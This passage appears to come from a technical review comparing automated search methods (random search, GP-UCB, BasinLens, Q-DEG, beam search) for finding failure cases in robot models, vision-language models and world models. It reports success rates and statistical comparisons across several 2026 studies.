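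Zhao and colleagues compare Q-DEG with two simpler methods. One draws scenes at random from a fixed distribution around the default scene. The other uses the same optimiser as Q-DEG but rewards only failure, so any difference between it and Q-DEG can be attributed to the quality-diversity part. They report that Q-DEG found more diverse scenes than both baselines, and that robot models became more robust when trained on their own successes in Q-DEG's scenes than when trained on data from either baseline.

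Unlike REVELIO, Q-DEG needs successful attempts to train on, so it sets the failure rate to zero for any scene in which all four attempts fail. REVELIO's strongest driving failures, which recurred on every new image, would therefore score zero. Q-DEG also needs access to the model's activations, which testers of commercial VLMs don't have. Cells based on the concepts in a scene would avoid the need for activations. For instance, if guided search had given a smaller reward for each further scene with distant debris in the second town, it might have used fewer queries on variants of that failure.

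### A Gaussian process on world models

*Where World Models Break* is the only one of these studies that compares a Gaussian process with random search. It tests world models, which predict what will happen in an environment after an agent takes certain actions. These models don't answer questions, so the results provide better evidence about search methods than about VLMs.

In the main experiment, an agent pushes a block towards a goal, and the search chooses the initial positions of all three. There are 12,016 valid combinations. Each query tests one combination in eight simulations and scores it based on the largest prediction errors. A run succeeds if it finds a combination that scores at least 1.60.

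The Gaussian process search is *GP-UCB*, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". It adds a multiple β of the standard deviation to each prediction and tests the candidate with the highest total. With predictions of 70% ± 5 and 50% ± 20, it chooses the first candidate if β is below 1.33 and the second if β is higher. Thompson sampling also balances prediction and uncertainty, but does so by drawing at random. The study's own method, BasinLens, chooses among GP-UCB's suggestions and small changes to the worst combinations found so far.

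| Queries per run | Random search | GP-UCB | BasinLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| 32 | 4.7% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |

Each figure is the share of 64 runs that succeeded. At 64 queries, BasinLens succeeded in 34 cases where the paired random run failed, and failed in six where the random run succeeded (p = 0.000004). BasinLens's lead over GP-UCB at this threshold is less certain. GP-UCB succeeded in 26 runs and random search in 7, a gap of almost four standard errors if the runs are treated as independent.

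Gaussian process search (GP-UCB) clearly beat random search here, in a comparison with far more repetition than REVELIO's. It needed some data first. After 16 queries, the average worst scores were nearly the same, at 1.370 for GP-UCB and 1.368 for random search. This fits REVELIO's finding on driving scenes that guided search did better with a warm-up than without one.

The retest gave a different result from REVELIO's. The study searched a smaller set of 576 combinations with 32 queries per run, then tested the worst combinations from each method in 16 new simulations. Their average scores were 1.292 for random search, 1.278 for GP-UCB and 1.311 for BasinLens. The comparison is loose because some selected combinations lacked complete measurements, but there is no sign that GP-UCB's failures were stronger. A random run tests one in 18 of the candidates, so it has a good chance of finding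 one close to the worst. The guided methods did converge more across runs. Random search selected 46 different combinations, GP-UCB 34 and BasinLens 27.

### Where random search kept up

Random search did best against the Gaussian process in another experiment from *Where World Models Break*, which had 431 combinations and 512 runs per method. A run succeeded if it tested at least one of the worst 5% of combinations (about 22).

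| Method | 8 queries | 16 queries | 32 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 36.1% | 56.2% | 82.8% |
| GP-UCB | 47.5% | 68.9% | 80.1% |
| BasinLens | 45.5% | 67.2% | 80.3% |
| Local changes only | 28.7% | 52.7% | 77.3% |
| Model with pairwise terms | 51.2% | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| Beam variant | 47.9% | 83.4% | 96.3% |

GP-UCB was well ahead at 8 and 16 queries, but by 32 queries random search was slightly ahead, by only about one standard error. Random search did well because the target was large. With 22 targets among 431 combinations, a random draw of 32 will include at least one target about 82% of the time. GP-UCB gained much less from its last 16 queries, possibly because some runs kept testing around an early result that wasn't among the worst.

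The row for pairwise terms bears on the open question of whether REVELIO's surrogate should give pairs of concepts their own weights. On the block-pushing task, a model with these terms beat GP-UCB by 16 points at 32 queries. But that task has only six coordinates, so the linear, squared and pairwise terms need just 27 coefficients. REVELIO's 30 driving concepts would need 466, leaving far less data to estimate each one.

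A search guided by a simple surrogate with a confidence bonus did worse than random search in a maze experiment with 480 inputs, each made up of a numbered starting condition (a "seed") and a short sequence of actions. After 16 queries, the worst error found averaged 4.04 for the surrogate search and 4.94 for random search. This is probably because the surrogate treated the seed as a number and scaled it down so far that inputs with the same actions but different seeds always counted as at least 95% alike. If the errors depend on the seed, this surrogate can hardly learn that. A third search, which kept the seed of a high-error input and changed the actions, averaged 5.11.

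A poor measure of similarity can therefore make a surrogate worse than using none. REVELIO's indoor scenes may be a milder case of this problem, since two kitchens that share most of their concepts can lead to different questions.

The study also included four tests on Atari games. The surrogate search found the largest error in two, random search in one, and the fourth was practically a tie. These tests used only 6 or 16 queries and four or eight runs, so they don't show that either method is better.

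### Beam search outside REVELIO

All four of the 2026 studies reward variety in some form. BasinLens gives a small bonus to inputs far from those already tested. REVELIO's surrogate phase is unusual in having no reward for variety.

Only *Where World Models Break* includes a version of beam search, the beam variant in the table above, and it differs from REVELIO's. This variant keeps the four worst inputs found so far and lists every valid input that differs from one of them in a single coordinate, but tests just one of these before updating the four. Like ISU-Test, it can therefore undo an early choice.

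After the first eight queries, the beam variant also uses a fitted model with pairwise terms, so its later success doesn't show that beam search beats a surrogate, especially as the pairwise model did equally well without the beam. The comparison is cleaner at eight queries, when the beam variant had succeeded in 47.9% of runs and GP-UCB in 47.5%, a difference chance could easily explain (p = 0.47). This is the only evidence from these studies on whether beam search or a Gaussian process finds failures faster, and it is limited to eight queries on a world model.
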